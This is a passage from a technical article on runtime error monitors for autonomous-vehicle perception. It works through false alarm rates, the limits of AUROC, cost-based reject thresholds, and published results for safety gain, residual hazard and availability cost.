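| Share of flags that are errors | 16.2% | 6.3% |

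The original threshold produces about five false alarms for each error it catches. The stricter one catches eight more errors but adds 1,960 false alarms, or 245 per additional error.

These numbers are invented, but real scores follow the same pattern. The next table uses the entropy results in *ShiftGuard*, with the false alarm rates calculated from the published error counts.

| Images flagged | Errors caught | False alarm rate | Share of flags that are errors |
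|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 427 of 708 | 6.2% | 42.7% |
| 2,000 | 610 of 708 | 15.0% | 30.5% |
| 3,000 | 665 of 708 | 25.1% | 22.2% |
| 5,000 | 700 of 708 | 46.3% | 14.0% |

Increasing the number of flagged images from 3,000 to 5,000 catches only 35 more errors. The classifier is wrong on 1.8% of those 2,000 extra images, compared with 7.1% of all images, so the monitor is mostly adding flags to predictions that are more reliable than average. It still misses eight errors after flagging half of the images.

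### When the model makes fewer errors

Suppose a better classifier has an error rate of 0.2% instead of 2%, while the miss rate stays at 5% and the false alarm rate at 10%. In 10,000 images it makes 20 errors, and the monitor catches 19. The monitor also flags 998 of the 9,980 correct predictions. The share of images flagged falls only from 11.7% to 10.2%, and 1.9% of the flagged images are misclassified.

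The new system is much safer because it misses one error in 10,000 images instead of ten. But a reviewer will look at about 53 flagged images for each error they find, and may well conclude that the monitor is broken. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) warns that people who see too many false alarms may start to ignore the real ones.

The effect is easiest to calculate with odds:

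odds that a flag is an error = (error rate / share correct) × (share of errors caught / false alarm rate)

In the running example, the odds that a flagged prediction is wrong are (2/98) × (95/10) = 0.19, or a probability of 16%. The first factor depends only on the classifier and falls by about a factor of ten when the error rate does. The second, 9.5, is the monitor's detection rate divided by its false alarm rate. For half of the flags to be errors, the two factors must multiply to 1. A monitor that catches 95% of the errors would then need a false alarm rate of 1.9% with the old classifier and 0.19% with the new one.

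A new classifier won't have exactly the same miss and false alarm rates, so the team has to measure both again. Its correct predictions may have higher confidence, which would reduce false alarms. But its remaining errors may also have high confidence, as with the vision transformer that Sikar and colleagues tested, and catching those requires a lower threshold.

### Why AUROC hides the problem

The AUROC compares one random error with one random correct prediction, so the sizes of the two groups don't affect it. Removing 90% of the errors at random would leave the expected AUROC unchanged but eliminate most of the true alarms.

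In the running example, the two thresholds give two points on the ROC curve. Joining them to the ends of the curve with straight lines gives an AUROC of about 0.94, which most papers would present as a very good result. Yet with that AUROC, 84% of flags can be false alarms when the error rate is 2%, and 98% when it is 0.2%.

*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) gives a similar comparison for tools that predict violent crime with an AUROC of about 0.70. Roughly 70% of their warnings are right when half of the people go on to offend, about 25% when a tenth do, and about 10% when 3% do.

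*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) argues that this doesn't make the AUROC misleading, because the AUROC was only ever meant to measure how well a score separates two groups. That is a fair defence of the measure, but it doesn't justify reporting the AUROC alone.

The usual alternative is the area under the precision-recall curve, which does depend on how common errors are. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows that it isn't generally better for comparing models when one group is rare. It can also overstate a monitor's performance, depending on which group counts as positive. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) points out that treating correct predictions as positives raises the result, because there are so many of them. In the running example,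 random scores would get about 0.98.

Neither area shows how many false alarms a system will produce in use, as *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026) notes for software that looks for early cancer. A team can avoid the dispute by publishing the four counts at its intended threshold and the error rate it expects in operation.

### An early driving experiment

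Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal (2018), in *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, were among the first to measure both sides of the trade-off for a driving network. Their network mapped each image from a simulated car's front camera directly to one of 200 steering angles. They ran it 128 times on each image with dropout on and computed the mutual information between the runs.

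They then drew the predicted direction on 200 randomly chosen test images and labelled each by hand. A prediction was unsafe if a straight line at that angle, covering about three seconds of driving, left the road. This is more lenient than counting every wrong class as an error. The network chose the exact angle only 67% of the time, but it was often off by just a few classes, which might not matter.

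Mutual information had an AUROC of 0.77. Michelmore and colleagues chose a threshold that favoured catching unsafe predictions, because missing one could lead to a crash. It caught 81% of the unsafe predictions and flagged 28% of the safe ones. In a second test, a threshold meant to predict crashes three seconds ahead caught 73% of them, again with 28% false alarms.

The share of images flagged depends on how common unsafe predictions are. If they made up 5% of the images, the monitor would flag 31% of all images, and about 13% of those flags would be correct. If they made up 20%, it would flag 39%, and 42% of those flags would be correct. The simulator sent about six images a second, so a 28% false alarm rate means between one and two false alarms every second of safe driving. The true rates may be somewhat worse, because the thresholds were fitted to the same data that produced these percentages.

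### False alarm rates measured in 2025 and 2026

Newer perception monitors don't necessarily do better, partly because some have a harder task. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, try to detect when a laser-scanner (LiDAR) system has overlooked a road user. They count a frame as an error if the detector misses any object in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide in front of the car. This happened in 918 of 6,019 test frames, or 15%. Their monitor looks for signs of error in the detector's internal activity over four successive frames. The last two columns below are calculated from their results.

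| Share of error frames caught | False alarm rate | Flagged rate | Share of flags that are errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% | 28% | 27% |
| 80% | 50% | 55% | 22% |
| 90% | 64% | 68% | 20% |
| 95% | 76% | 79% | 18% |

Flagging frames at random would be right 15% of the time, so at the strictest setting the monitor is hardly better than chance. Confidence did even worse, with an AUROC of 0.44. Yatbaz and colleagues suggest that frames with a missed object tend to contain more objects, so at least one of them is likely to get a high confidence score. A score that works for misclassified signs can therefore fail for overlooked objects.

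Two other projects measured false alarms in ordinary driving, where any flag counts as a false alarm. *LSRE* (2025) tested a detector of risky situations on 30 minutes of uneventful simulated driving. The detector raised false alarms on 8.29% of frames, and on 0.98% after a filter smoothed its output over time. *Gating Before Commitment* (2026) reports 0.34 false triggers per minute in city driving without conflicts between road users, based on two triggers in just under six minutes. With so few events, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one every 24 minutes to more than one a minute.

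The number of false alarms per minute is more useful to a vehicle designer than the percentage of frames flagged. Over half an hour, one per cent of frames could be a single 18-second interruption or hundreds of brief ones, and passengers would notice the difference.

### What reduces the overlap and what only moves the threshold

If the score separated errors from correct predictions perfectly, the monitor in the running example would need to flag only 2% of the images instead of 11.7%. Moving the threshold can't close this gap, because it only trades missed errors for false alarms. Replacing the minimum rule with a quantile or adding a statistical guarantee has the same limitation.

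Rabanser and Papernot trace the gap between real and perfect abstention to several sources, including ambiguous images, a model too weak for the task, scores that rank some wrong predictions above correct ones, and chance variation in small samples. Clearer images, a better model or a better score can reduce the overlap between the scores of correct and wrong predictions.

Better scores help, but usually not by much. With the monitor catching 95% of errors, Yatbaz and colleagues lowered its false alarm rate from 82% to 76% by using four frames instead of one. Shin and Kim found that adding their measure of unusual features to confidence helped most on networks whose confidence alone separated errors from correct predictions poorly, so a team can estimate the gain before building anything. Adding a poor score does the most harm at a strict threshold. In *ShiftGuard*, adding the feature distance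 raised missed errors from eight to 34 when the monitor flagged half the images.

Information from outside the model can make a larger difference. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) check a person detector against a second, general-purpose vision network. They train a monitor to compare the two networks' internal descriptions of an image and flag the image if the descriptions don't match. The threshold allows 5% false alarms. The detector found 64.3% of the people across all images and 84.5% of those in the images the monitor accepted. With three monitors that used only the detector's own features, it found about 65% of the people in the accepted images.

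The 5% applies only to images in which the detector found everyone, so it gives little idea of how much the monitor flags overall. The people found in accepted images can't outnumber those found in all images, so accepted images contain at most 64.3/84.5, or 76%, of all the people, and flagged images contain at least 24%.

A second check can run on just the inputs that the first monitor flags, which makes a slow or resource-intensive method practical. For example, it might clear 80% of the false alarms but wrongly clear 4% of the flagged errors.

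| | Errors still flagged | False alarms | Flagged rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 190 | 980 | 11.7% | 5% |
| Original threshold and second check | 182 | 196 | 3.8% | 9% |
| Stricter threshold and second check | 190 | 588 | 7.8% | 5% |

A second check can only remove flags, so adding it to the original threshold raises the miss rate. Combining it with the stricter threshold keeps the miss rate at 5% and still avoids 392 of the 980 false alarms. This depends on the second check making different mistakes from the first. Another network with the same camera and training data may confidently repeat the original error, and the check would then remove the flag from a real misclassification.

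### Was the correct prediction only lucky?

Some people would say that many of these false alarms are justified. If a sign is so blurred that the model can barely distinguish 30 from 80, its prediction will be right about half the time. The monitor should flag the image either way, because the decision has to be based on the information available at the time. This is a stronger version of Asgharnezhad and colleagues' view that an uncertain but correct prediction is a fortunate outcome.

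The argument holds for guesses, and it also explains why a monitor can be informative even when most of its flags are false alarms. In the running example, 16% of flagged predictions are wrong, compared with 0.11% of accepted ones, so a flagged prediction is roughly 140 times as likely to be wrong.

But luck can't account for most of the false alarms. Guesses that are right half the time produce about one error for every correct answer. The monitor flags 190 errors, so even if every one of them was a guess, only about 190 of the 980 false alarms should be lucky guesses. The other 790 or so need a different explanation. With the better classifier, luck accounts for at most about 19 of the 998 false alarms.

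The stop sign for which one network's output differed from the others' is probably among the rest. The sign was easy to read, and all five networks classified it correctly. The monitor flagged it because of a quirk in one network, so it seems reasonable to call the flag an error by the monitor.

A team can estimate how many false alarms belong to each group by showing a sample of the flagged images to several people who don't know the model's answer. If they disagree or can't read the sign, abstaining was the right decision, and a sharper camera may help. If they all read it easily, the team should look for a better score or add similar images to the training data. The vehicle slows down in both cases, so the flagged rate should include both groups.

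## Weighing missed errors against lost availability

The flagged rate measures how often a vehicle has to slow down. Whether slowing down that often is worth it depends on how bad a missed error is compared with a false alarm. A team can calculate where the threshold should be by putting a number on how bad each one is. If it can't or doesn't want to do that, it can set a limit on missed errors instead.

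### The cost rule

Let M be the cost of a missed error and F the cost of a false alarm, in the same unit. Assume for now that accepting a correct prediction and flagging a wrong one both cost nothing. If a prediction has a probability q of being wrong, accepting it costs qM on average and flagging it costs (1 − q)F. Flagging is cheaper when (1 − q)F < qM, which rearranges to

q > F/(M + F)

If a missed error is as bad as 99 false alarms, the monitor should flag every prediction with more than a 1% chance of being wrong. If a missed error is only as bad as one false alarm, it should flag only predictions that are more likely wrong than right. Both thresholds come from a standard formula for two-way decisions with unequal costs. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) warns that some tables of costs are economically incoherent, so the costs need checking before use.

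Chow (1970), in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, described an older rule in which every abstention has a price A, whether or not the prediction was right. Accepting still costs qM, but flagging now always costs A, so the monitor should flag when

q > A/M

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through a case with two classes in which abstaining is 0.2 times as bad as an error. The system accepts a prediction if the predicted class has a probability above 0.8 and abstains otherwise. It accepts at both 0.88 and 0.96, so the probability estimates only need to be accurate near the threshold. With two classes, q can't exceed 1/2, so a system following Chow's rule would never abstain if a flag were more than half as bad as an error.

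Chow's rule fits a vehicle better, because the car slows down whether the flagged prediction was right or wrong. But the two rules agree if M in the first rule is the extra cost of missing an error instead of catching it. For example, if a missed error costs 100 units and any flag costs 1, Chow's threshold is 1/100. Catching the error saves 99 units, so the first rule has M = 99 and F = 1, and its threshold is also 1/100.

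An evaluation that doesn't penalize abstention can make a useless system look good. *Beyond Balanced Accuracy* (2026), which compares models for inspecting power lines from drones, assigns separate costs to a missed defect, a false alarm and an abstention that sends the image to a person. If the abstention cost were zero, a model that abstained on every image would have a total cost of zero.

### Pricing the two thresholds

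In the running example, one threshold gives ten missed errors and 980 false alarms, and the other gives two missed errors and 2,940 false alarms. The table shows the total harm from missed errors and false alarms over 10,000 images, with one false alarm as the unit.

| | M/F = 2 | M/F = 50 | M/F = 1,000 | M/F = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 400 | 10,000 | 200,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Original threshold | 1,000 | 1,480 | 10,980 | 100,980 |
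| Stricter threshold | 2,944 | 3,040 | 4,940 | 22,940 |
| Flag everything | 9,800 | 9,800 | 9,800 | 9,800 |

Each option has the lowest total in one column. The original threshold catches 190 errors and raises 980 false alarms, so it beats having no monitor when M/F exceeds 980/190, or about 5.2. The stricter threshold beats the original only when M/F exceeds 245, because it raises 245 extra false alarms for each extra error it catches. When M/F exceeds 3,430, flagging everything has the lowest total, so the vehicle would do better without the classifier.

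The figure of 245 depends on only eight errors. Another test set of the same size could easily have a different number of errors between the two thresholds. A 95% interval for a count of eight runs from about 3.5 to 15.8, so the true ratio could be anywhere from about 125 to 570. A team that thinks a missed error is as bad as 300 false alarms can't tell from these data which threshold is better.

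The break-even ratio also rises as the classifier improves. With the better classifier from the earlier comparison, which makes a tenth as many errors, the monitor is worth using only when M/F exceeds 998/19, or about 53.

Gaus, Charaja and Haeufle (2026), in *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy*, choose the threshold by minimising the same kind of total on validation data:

J = C_err × remaining error rate + C_def × flagged rate

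Here C_err is the cost of acting on an error and C_def is the cost of each deferral, as in Chow's rule. Counting the deferral cost of flagged errors as well as false alarms raises the two break-even ratios in the running example from 5.2 to 6.2 and from 245 to 246. In experiments on recognising people's activities, the best threshold was 1.0, which accepts everything, when errors cost little more than deferrals, and 0.236 when an error cost 20 times as much as a deferral.

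They also found that the choice of threshold mattered far more than the choice of uncertainty score. On first-person video, where the model was wrong 36.5% of the time, acting on only the most confident 10% of predictions cut the error rate to 19.9%. Replacing entropy with another score computed from the same probabilities changed the accuracy by less than half a percentage point. In a simple navigation simulation, the collision rate rose from 7% to 35% as the robot acted on more of its predictions, but four scores gave nearly the same collision rate when the robot acted equally often. The simulation assigned activity labels to left, right and straight ahead by an arbitrary rule, so its collision rates are not evidence about real robots. The comparison does suggest that a team with limited time should assess the harm from missed errors and lost availability before trying more scores.

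### Where the rule goes wrong

The formula F/(M + F) needs a well-calibrated probability of error, and few uncertainty scores provide one. If 5% of the predictions a network makes with 0.99 confidence are wrong, a monitor meant to accept at most a 1% risk of error would accept a 5% risk on those predictions. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) warns that fixed cost thresholds don't guarantee error rates when the classifier is overconfident. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule doesn't give the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

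A team can avoid the problem by trying each threshold on the threshold-setting set, adding M times the number of missed errors to F times the number of false alarms, and choosing the threshold with the lowest total. This requires only a score that ranks predictions sensibly, but when there are few errors the result is as uncertain as the 245 above.

Some errors are also more serious than others. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) gives a general form of Chow's rule, in which the system abstains when the expected loss from its prediction exceeds the loss assigned to abstaining. The expected loss is the sum, over all classes, of the probability of each class times the loss from making this prediction when that class is the true one.

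For example, suppose the penalty is 5 for a flag, 1,000 for reading a 30 sign as an 80, and 10 for confusing two crossing signs. The model reads one sign as an 80, with a 2% chance that it is a 30. The average penalty for accepting that prediction is 20, so the monitor should flag it. The model reads another sign as a pedestrian crossing, with a 20% chance that it is a school crossing. The average penalty for accepting that prediction is only 2, so the monitor should let it through, even though the model is much less confident.

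*Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction* (2026) gives severe failures more weight in training. The model predicted 85.1% of severe failures with ordinary balanced training and 98.5% with fixed weights for severity, but its false alarm rate rose from 14.3% to 33.3%. When fixed weights were compared with weights that adapted to the situation at about the same false alarm rate, the model caught 98.4% of severe failures with fixed weights and 98.6% with adaptive ones. Most of the improvement in safety therefore came from accepting more false alarms.

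The hardest part is setting the costs. Franc and colleagues point out that the penalty for abstaining is difficult to set when its units differ from those of the penalty for an error, such as seconds of delay and number of injuries. Converting both to money requires an estimate of how often a missed error leads to an accident, which few teams know to within a factor of ten. Suppose one missed error in 100,000 leads to an accident costing $5 million, so M is $50. A false alarm delays one passenger by ten seconds, so at $18 an hour F is 5 cents. The ratio is 1,000, and the stricter threshold is better. If only one missed error in a million leads to such an accident, the ratio is 100 and the original threshold is better.

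### When a monitor costs more than it saves

Sometimes it is better to have no monitor at all. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) tested failure monitors on simulated robot arms that pick up and move objects. When a monitor raised an alarm, the robot stopped, reset and tried again. The study measured losses in resets, counting the time for a typical successful attempt as a tenth of a reset. An undetected failure only wasted time until the attempt reached its limit of 220 steps.

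They calculated the highest false alarm rate at which acting on alarms is still worthwhile. In simplified form, it is

f* = p/(1 − p) × d × (saving per failure caught) / (cost per false alarm)

where p is the share of attempts that fail and d is the share of failures that the monitor catches. In one of the two main tests, p was 13.7% and d was 87.9%. The average alarm on a failing attempt came at step 133, so stopping saved only about 0.09 resets. A false alarm cost about 1.24 resets, because the robot had to start again. The break-even false alarm rate was therefore 1.0%, but the monitor's actual rate was 7.25%. In the other test, the break-even rate was 0.45% and the actual rate 7.04%.

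Even for a detector that recognised every failure at the first step, the highest acceptable false alarm rate in these tests was only 2.0% to 3.3%. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues chose thresholds to minimise cost, five of eight combinations of monitor and response raised no alarms on the test data. Standard measures of detection and timing would not have revealed this. The monitors passed on those measures in 61 of 75 comparisons, but the cost calculation did not show a monitor to be better than doing nothing in any of the 15 matching cases.

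In the simulation, every failure was a timeout and nothing broke, so the benefit of catching a failure was less than a tenth of the loss from a false alarm. Missing an error is far worse when it can cause a collision, but the same calculation applies to a vehicle. It should use the false alarm rate measured on new data, because the team in this study aimed for 5% on validation data and got about 7% on new data.

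### A limit instead of a price

The alternative is to set a maximum miss rate and choose the threshold that meets it with the fewest false alarms. For a single score, this is the highest threshold that meets the limit, with a margin that accounts for the number of errors, as in the Neyman-Pearson rule. In the running example, a 5% limit on the observed miss rate gives the original threshold, and a 1% limit gives the stricter one.

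Franc and colleagues study two alternatives to Chow's rule. One accepts as many predictions as possible while keeping the expected loss on accepted predictions below a target. The other fixes the share to accept and minimises that loss. They prove that all three problems have the same kind of solution, which is to accept predictions with an expected loss below some threshold, reject those above it, and if necessary choose at random among those exactly at it. A limit on the miss rate leads to the same ordering of predictions when all errors are equally serious, because flagging the predictions most likely to be wrong catches the most errors for a given number of false alarms. So a team that weights errors against abstentions needs the same monitor as a team that sets a limit, though they may choose different thresholds.

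When the classifier improves, meeting a fixed limit on the miss rate takes more false alarms per error caught. Tightening the limit from 5% to 1% adds 245 false alarms for each extra error caught. With the better classifier and the same two pairs of rates, it catches 0.8 more errors in 10,000 images and adds 1,996 false alarms, or about 2,500 per extra error, which is ten times as many. This is another reason to limit the remaining error rate instead.

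### When an engineer would refuse to trade

Many safety engineers would object to calculating M/F at all. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) defines an acceptable system as one that meets all its safety constraints, which may include limits on total risk, on risk to individuals and on particular patterns of harm. Under this definition, saving passengers time can't make up for breaking one of these limits.

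This objection is strongest when one group benefits and another is harmed. Passengers benefit from fewer false alarms, but a pedestrian hit because of a missed error does not. The objection is also strong when the harm is concentrated. If the ten missed errors were all on the sign outside one school, the average harm would be the same, but few people would accept that. An engineer may also refuse because the law sets a limit, or because nobody can estimate M well enough for the calculation to be meaningful.

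*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes the industry's usual criterion, positive risk balance, under which a self-driving car should be at least as safe as a human driver. This trade-off allows some harm as long as the total is low enough, but the paper adds that a credible target should consider whether vulnerable road users face more risk.

The usual reply is that choosing a threshold implies a relative weight for missed errors and false alarms, even if nobody states it. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) describes Chow's result that the slope of the curve of errors against rejections equals the rejection threshold. At any threshold, the slope shows how many more errors the system would catch for each additional flag, and therefore which weighting would make that threshold the best one. An engineer who accepts a 5% miss rate when 1% was available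 has decided, even without doing the calculation, that avoiding one more error isn't worth 245 false alarms.

The reply's arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't show that the number of false alarms per avoided error should determine the threshold. A limit on missed errors can protect people whose risk doesn't show up in an average. It seems best to set that limit first, for safety reasons, and then calculate how many false alarms avoiding one more error would add. If it would add only three, the limit is too loose and the team should go below it. If it would add 10,000, improving the sensor or the classifier would probably prevent more harm than lowering the threshold.

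### Budgets for object detectors

*Cost-Sensitive Uncertainty-Based Failure Recognition for Object Detection* (Kassem Sbeyti, Karg and colleagues, 2024) uses limits because the costs are hard to define. Its system discards detections with high uncertainty. This removes false detections, but when a discarded detection is correct, the system misses a real object, such as a pedestrian. In a sign classifier, the same mistake would be a false alarm.

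The user sets a budget in one of two ways: keep at least a given share of correct detections and remove as many false ones as possible, or remove at least a given share of false detections and lose as few correct ones as possible. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Compare each validation detection with the labels. It is correct if the class is right and the box overlaps the true box enough. The overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and the algorithm repeats the comparison for six minimum overlaps from 0.5 to 0.75.
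2. Add up the detection's uncertainty about the class and its uncertainty about the position of the box, using two weights between 0 and 1.
3. Draw the ROC curve for this combined score and find the point that meets the budget.
4. Try other weights, 50 times in all, and keep those with the lowest average error.
5. Use the threshold at the chosen point.

The tests used EfficientDet-D0, a small object detector, on two collections of driving images, KITTI and BDD100K, and on CODA, a collection of unusual road scenes. When set to keep 95% of correct detections, the system removed about 72% of false detections on KITTI, 38% on BDD100K and 46% on CODA. Combining the two kinds of uncertainty with optimised weights removed 3 to 12% more false detections than using them separately or simply adding them. Monte Carlo dropout contributed very little and increased the time per image from 35 to 190 milliseconds.

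With the same 5% budget, the system would remove far more false detections per correct one lost on BDD100K than on KITTI. False detections on KITTI were only 2% as numerous as correct ones, so for every 10,000 correct detections, the system would lose 500 and remove about 144 of 200 false ones. On BDD100K, where the figure was 31%, it would remove about 1,180 of 3,100 false detections for the same loss. These calculations are rough because the number of false detections changes with the required overlap, but the direction is clear.

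Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues derive a condition for when discarding detections improves a detector's F1 score. The share of correct detections lost, multiplied by the total number of correct, false and missed detections, must not exceed the number of false detections removed. BDD100K met the condition even when the required overlap was below 0.5, but KITTI met it only at 0.8, where more boxes count as false. On an already accurate detector, a 5% budget can do more harm than good. A car would be safer keeping a doubtful box as a possible obstacle than deleting it.

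### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

The three measures by Guerin and colleagues put safety and availability side by side without converting one into the other. They start with two scores for what happens after each prediction: a safety return S, which falls when something dangerous happens, and a mission return R, which falls when the system stops doing its job. Averaged over the test inputs, the measures are

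safety gain = S(with monitor) − S(without monitor)

residual hazard = S(perfect model) − S(with monitor)

availability cost = R(without monitor) − R(with monitor)

The first two measures always add up to the hazard the model would cause without a monitor. In the simplest version, S is 0 for a missed error and 1 otherwise, while R is 0 for a false alarm and 1 otherwise. The three measures are then the numbers of flagged errors, missed errors and false alarms, each divided by the number of inputs.

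| | Original threshold | Stricter threshold | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety gain | 190 / 10,000 = 0.0190 | 0.0198 | 0.0200 |
| Residual hazard | 10 / 10,000 = 0.0010 | 0.0002 | 0 |
| Availability cost | 980 / 10,000 = 0.0980 | 0.2940 | 0.9800 |

In this version, residual hazard equals the remaining error rate, and the average cost per image is M times the residual hazard plus F times the availability cost. The availability cost of 0.098 is lower than the flagged rate of 0.117 because it excludes flagged errors.

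The measures are more useful when S reflects how dangerous each error is. Suppose 60 of the 200 errors are dangerous and count as 1 each, while the other 140 count as 0.1 each, for a total hazard of 74. If the monitor misses ten errors and six of them are dangerous, the remaining hazard is 6.4. The monitor has then caught 95% of the errors but removed only 91% of the hazard.

### How the definition changes the result

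Guerin and colleagues tried different definitions of the returns in three applications, and only the first compares two monitors. Both detect unusual images from CIFAR-10 with altered brightness, one using features from the classifier and the other using features from a separate autoencoder. When scored on catching the classifier's errors, the autoencoder monitor had a safety gain of 0.184 and an availability cost of 0.304, while the classifier-based monitor had 0.074 and 0.154. The autoencoder monitor's higher safety gain outweighs its higher availability cost if a missed error counts for more than about 1.4 false alarms.

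The second definition counted every image with altered brightness as dangerous, even if the classifier labeled it correctly. The autoencoder was much better at finding these images, but the ability to detect unusual lighting would be a poor reason to use it in a car whose classifier handles most dark images correctly.

In the second application, a simulated car had to brake for a pedestrian stepping out from between parked cars. A single monitor looked good when judged frame by frame, but much worse when judged by how many accidents it prevented and how long it let the car run.

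| | Judged by frame | Judged by accidents and running time |
|---|---|---|
| Safety gain | 0.187 | 0.075 |
| Residual hazard | 0.060 | 0.075 |
| Availability cost | 0.065 | 0.800 |

The monitor caught about three-quarters of the frames with errors but prevented only half of the accidents. Accidents occurred in about 15% of the 53 simulations, so it prevented roughly four out of eight. Availability fell so much because one alarm stopped the car for the rest of the simulation. A false alarm rate that seems small per frame can stop nearly every journey if the vehicle cannot start again.

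The third application was a drone choosing where to make an emergency landing. The monitor's safety gain was 0.805 when judged by how well it rejected dangerous landing sites, but 0.108 when judged by the site the drone finally chose. Rejecting a good site could leave the drone with no better option than opening its parachute where it was. False alarms therefore reduced safety as well as availability, which separate counts of errors and false alarms can't show.

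### Two recent studies with the same measures

Dario and colleagues applied the measures to a system that finds the runway in images taken from a landing aircraft. They counted an image as an error if the detector missed the runway or drew a false or badly placed box. This happened in 20.2% of 2,212 synthetic test images, which showed 79 runways that were not in the training data.

Three monitors ran one after another. The first checked whether the aircraft's position and angle were within the permitted approach. The second compared the image's brightness, colour saturation, entropy and quantity of edges with those of the training images. The third checked whether the detector's internal features were similar to those of its correct predictions. The last two columns below are calculated from the monitors' results.

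| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Flagged rate | Share of flags that are errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 20.5% | 22% |
| Image properties | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 19.1% | 21% |
| Internal features | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 10.6% | 38% |
| Position and features | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 27.7% | 27% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 40.8% | 24% |

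Together, the monitors rejected about half of the errors, with an availability loss of 0.311. Dario and colleagues take the nearly additive safety gains as evidence that the monitors complement one another, but they say the availability loss is still too great for safety-critical use.

The three monitors together flagged 40.8% of the images and caught 48% of the errors, whereas flagging the same share at random would catch 40.8%. Their safety gains were nearly additive, but monitors that flagged different images at random would have nearly additive gains too. Only the monitor of internal features was clearly better than random, since 38% of the images it flagged were errors, compared with 20% of all images. The position monitor has another purpose, because an aircraft outside the permitted approach shouldn't rely on the system even if the system finds the runway. The monitor of image properties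 is hard to justify on these images. Adding it to the other two catches errors on another 2.3% of all images but raises false alarms on another 10.8%, so it is worthwhile only if a missed error is at least as bad as about 4.7 false alarms.

The monitor did much better on deliberately damaged images, but partly by rejecting all of them. With medium noise, the detector was wrong on 60% of the images. The monitor had a safety gain of 0.600, no residual hazard and an availability cost of 0.400. The gain and the cost add up to 1 because the monitor rejected every image, including the 40% that the detector got right.

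*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) describes a monitor with the opposite problem. It uses conditions such as weather, time of day and image contrast to predict whether an object detector will overlook something. Its rules are human-readable and "fuzzy", meaning that an image can partly belong to several groups of conditions. The researchers tested the monitor on BDD100K images, after excluding conditions in which the detector was known to be unreliable.

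| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.202 | 0.194 | 0.236 |
| Decision tree | 0.193 | 0.221 | 0.206 |
| Neural network | 0.033 | 0.442 | 0.050 |
| Fuzzy rules | 0.018 | 0.397 | 0.014 |

The fuzzy monitor reduced availability the least because it rarely flagged anything. It caught about 4% of the images with overlooked objects. A second test counted only overlooked cars that could lead to a collision with a stopped car ahead. The monitor caught none of the images with such cars, so its safety gain was zero, and it still flagged 3% of the images unnecessarily. The test probably included only about 11 images with such cars, so it is weak evidence of how the monitor would do on a larger set.

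Salvi and colleagues conclude that the monitor improves safety while maintaining availability. They attribute the low safety gain to the excluded conditions, which left few errors to catch. This explanation is plausible for the collision test but not for the first test, where about 40% of the images still contained an undetected error after monitoring.

Safety gain and residual hazard should add up to the same total for every monitor tested on the same images, because that total is the hazard without a monitor. Here the sums range from 0.396 for the random monitor to 0.475 for the neural network, so either the monitors were tested on different images or some of the numbers are wrong. Small differences between the monitors' scores therefore mean little. The readable rules may still help engineers decide where the detector should operate, but these results give no good reason to rely on them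 to catch errors on the road.

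## Acting on the flag in a moving vehicle

For a given loss of availability, the number of interruptions passengers notice depends on how many images the camera takes, how the flags cluster in time and what the vehicle does in response.

### From images to alarms per hour

A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour. At a false alarm rate of 0.04%, the figure from the 2024 study of digits and photographs, the monitor would flag about 14 correct predictions an hour. If the car braked each time, it would brake about every four minutes. The running example's false alarm rate of 10% would produce 3,600 false alarms an hour, or one a second. The count would be lower for a sign reader, which runs only when there is a sign to read, but a monitor on lane-keeping or obstacle detection runs all the time.

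At ten images a second, a test set of 10,000 images covers less than 17 minutes of driving. Even if the monitor flagged none of the 9,800 correct predictions, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.03% at 95% confidence, or 11 flagged images an hour. This calculation assumes that the images are independent, but images from the same drive are correlated.

### Waiting for more than one flag

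A persistence filter makes the vehicle act only when the monitor has flagged at least k of the last n images. It removes brief false alarms but delays the response to real errors. The delay is at least k − 1 intervals between images, and longer if the monitor does not flag some of the images in between.

The table shows the effect on a monitor that checks ten images a second and has a 10% false alarm rate. The second column is the number of images an hour at which the rule would trigger if false alarms were independent.

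| Rule | Triggers per hour | Shortest delay | Distance at 50 km/h | Distance at 120 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every flag | 3,600 | 0 s | 0 m | 0 m |
| 2 of 3 | 1,008 | 0.1 s | 1.4 m | 3.3 m |
| 3 of 5 | 308 | 0.2 s | 2.8 m | 6.7 m |
| 5 of 10 | 59 | 0.4 s | 5.6 m | 13.3 m |
| 8 of 10 | 0.01 | 0.7 s | 9.7 m | 23.3 m |

The last row's estimate of one false trigger every 74 hours, for a wait of 0.7 seconds, is probably too optimistic. Neighbouring images show nearly the same scene, so whatever made the network uncertain in one image is usually still there in the next.

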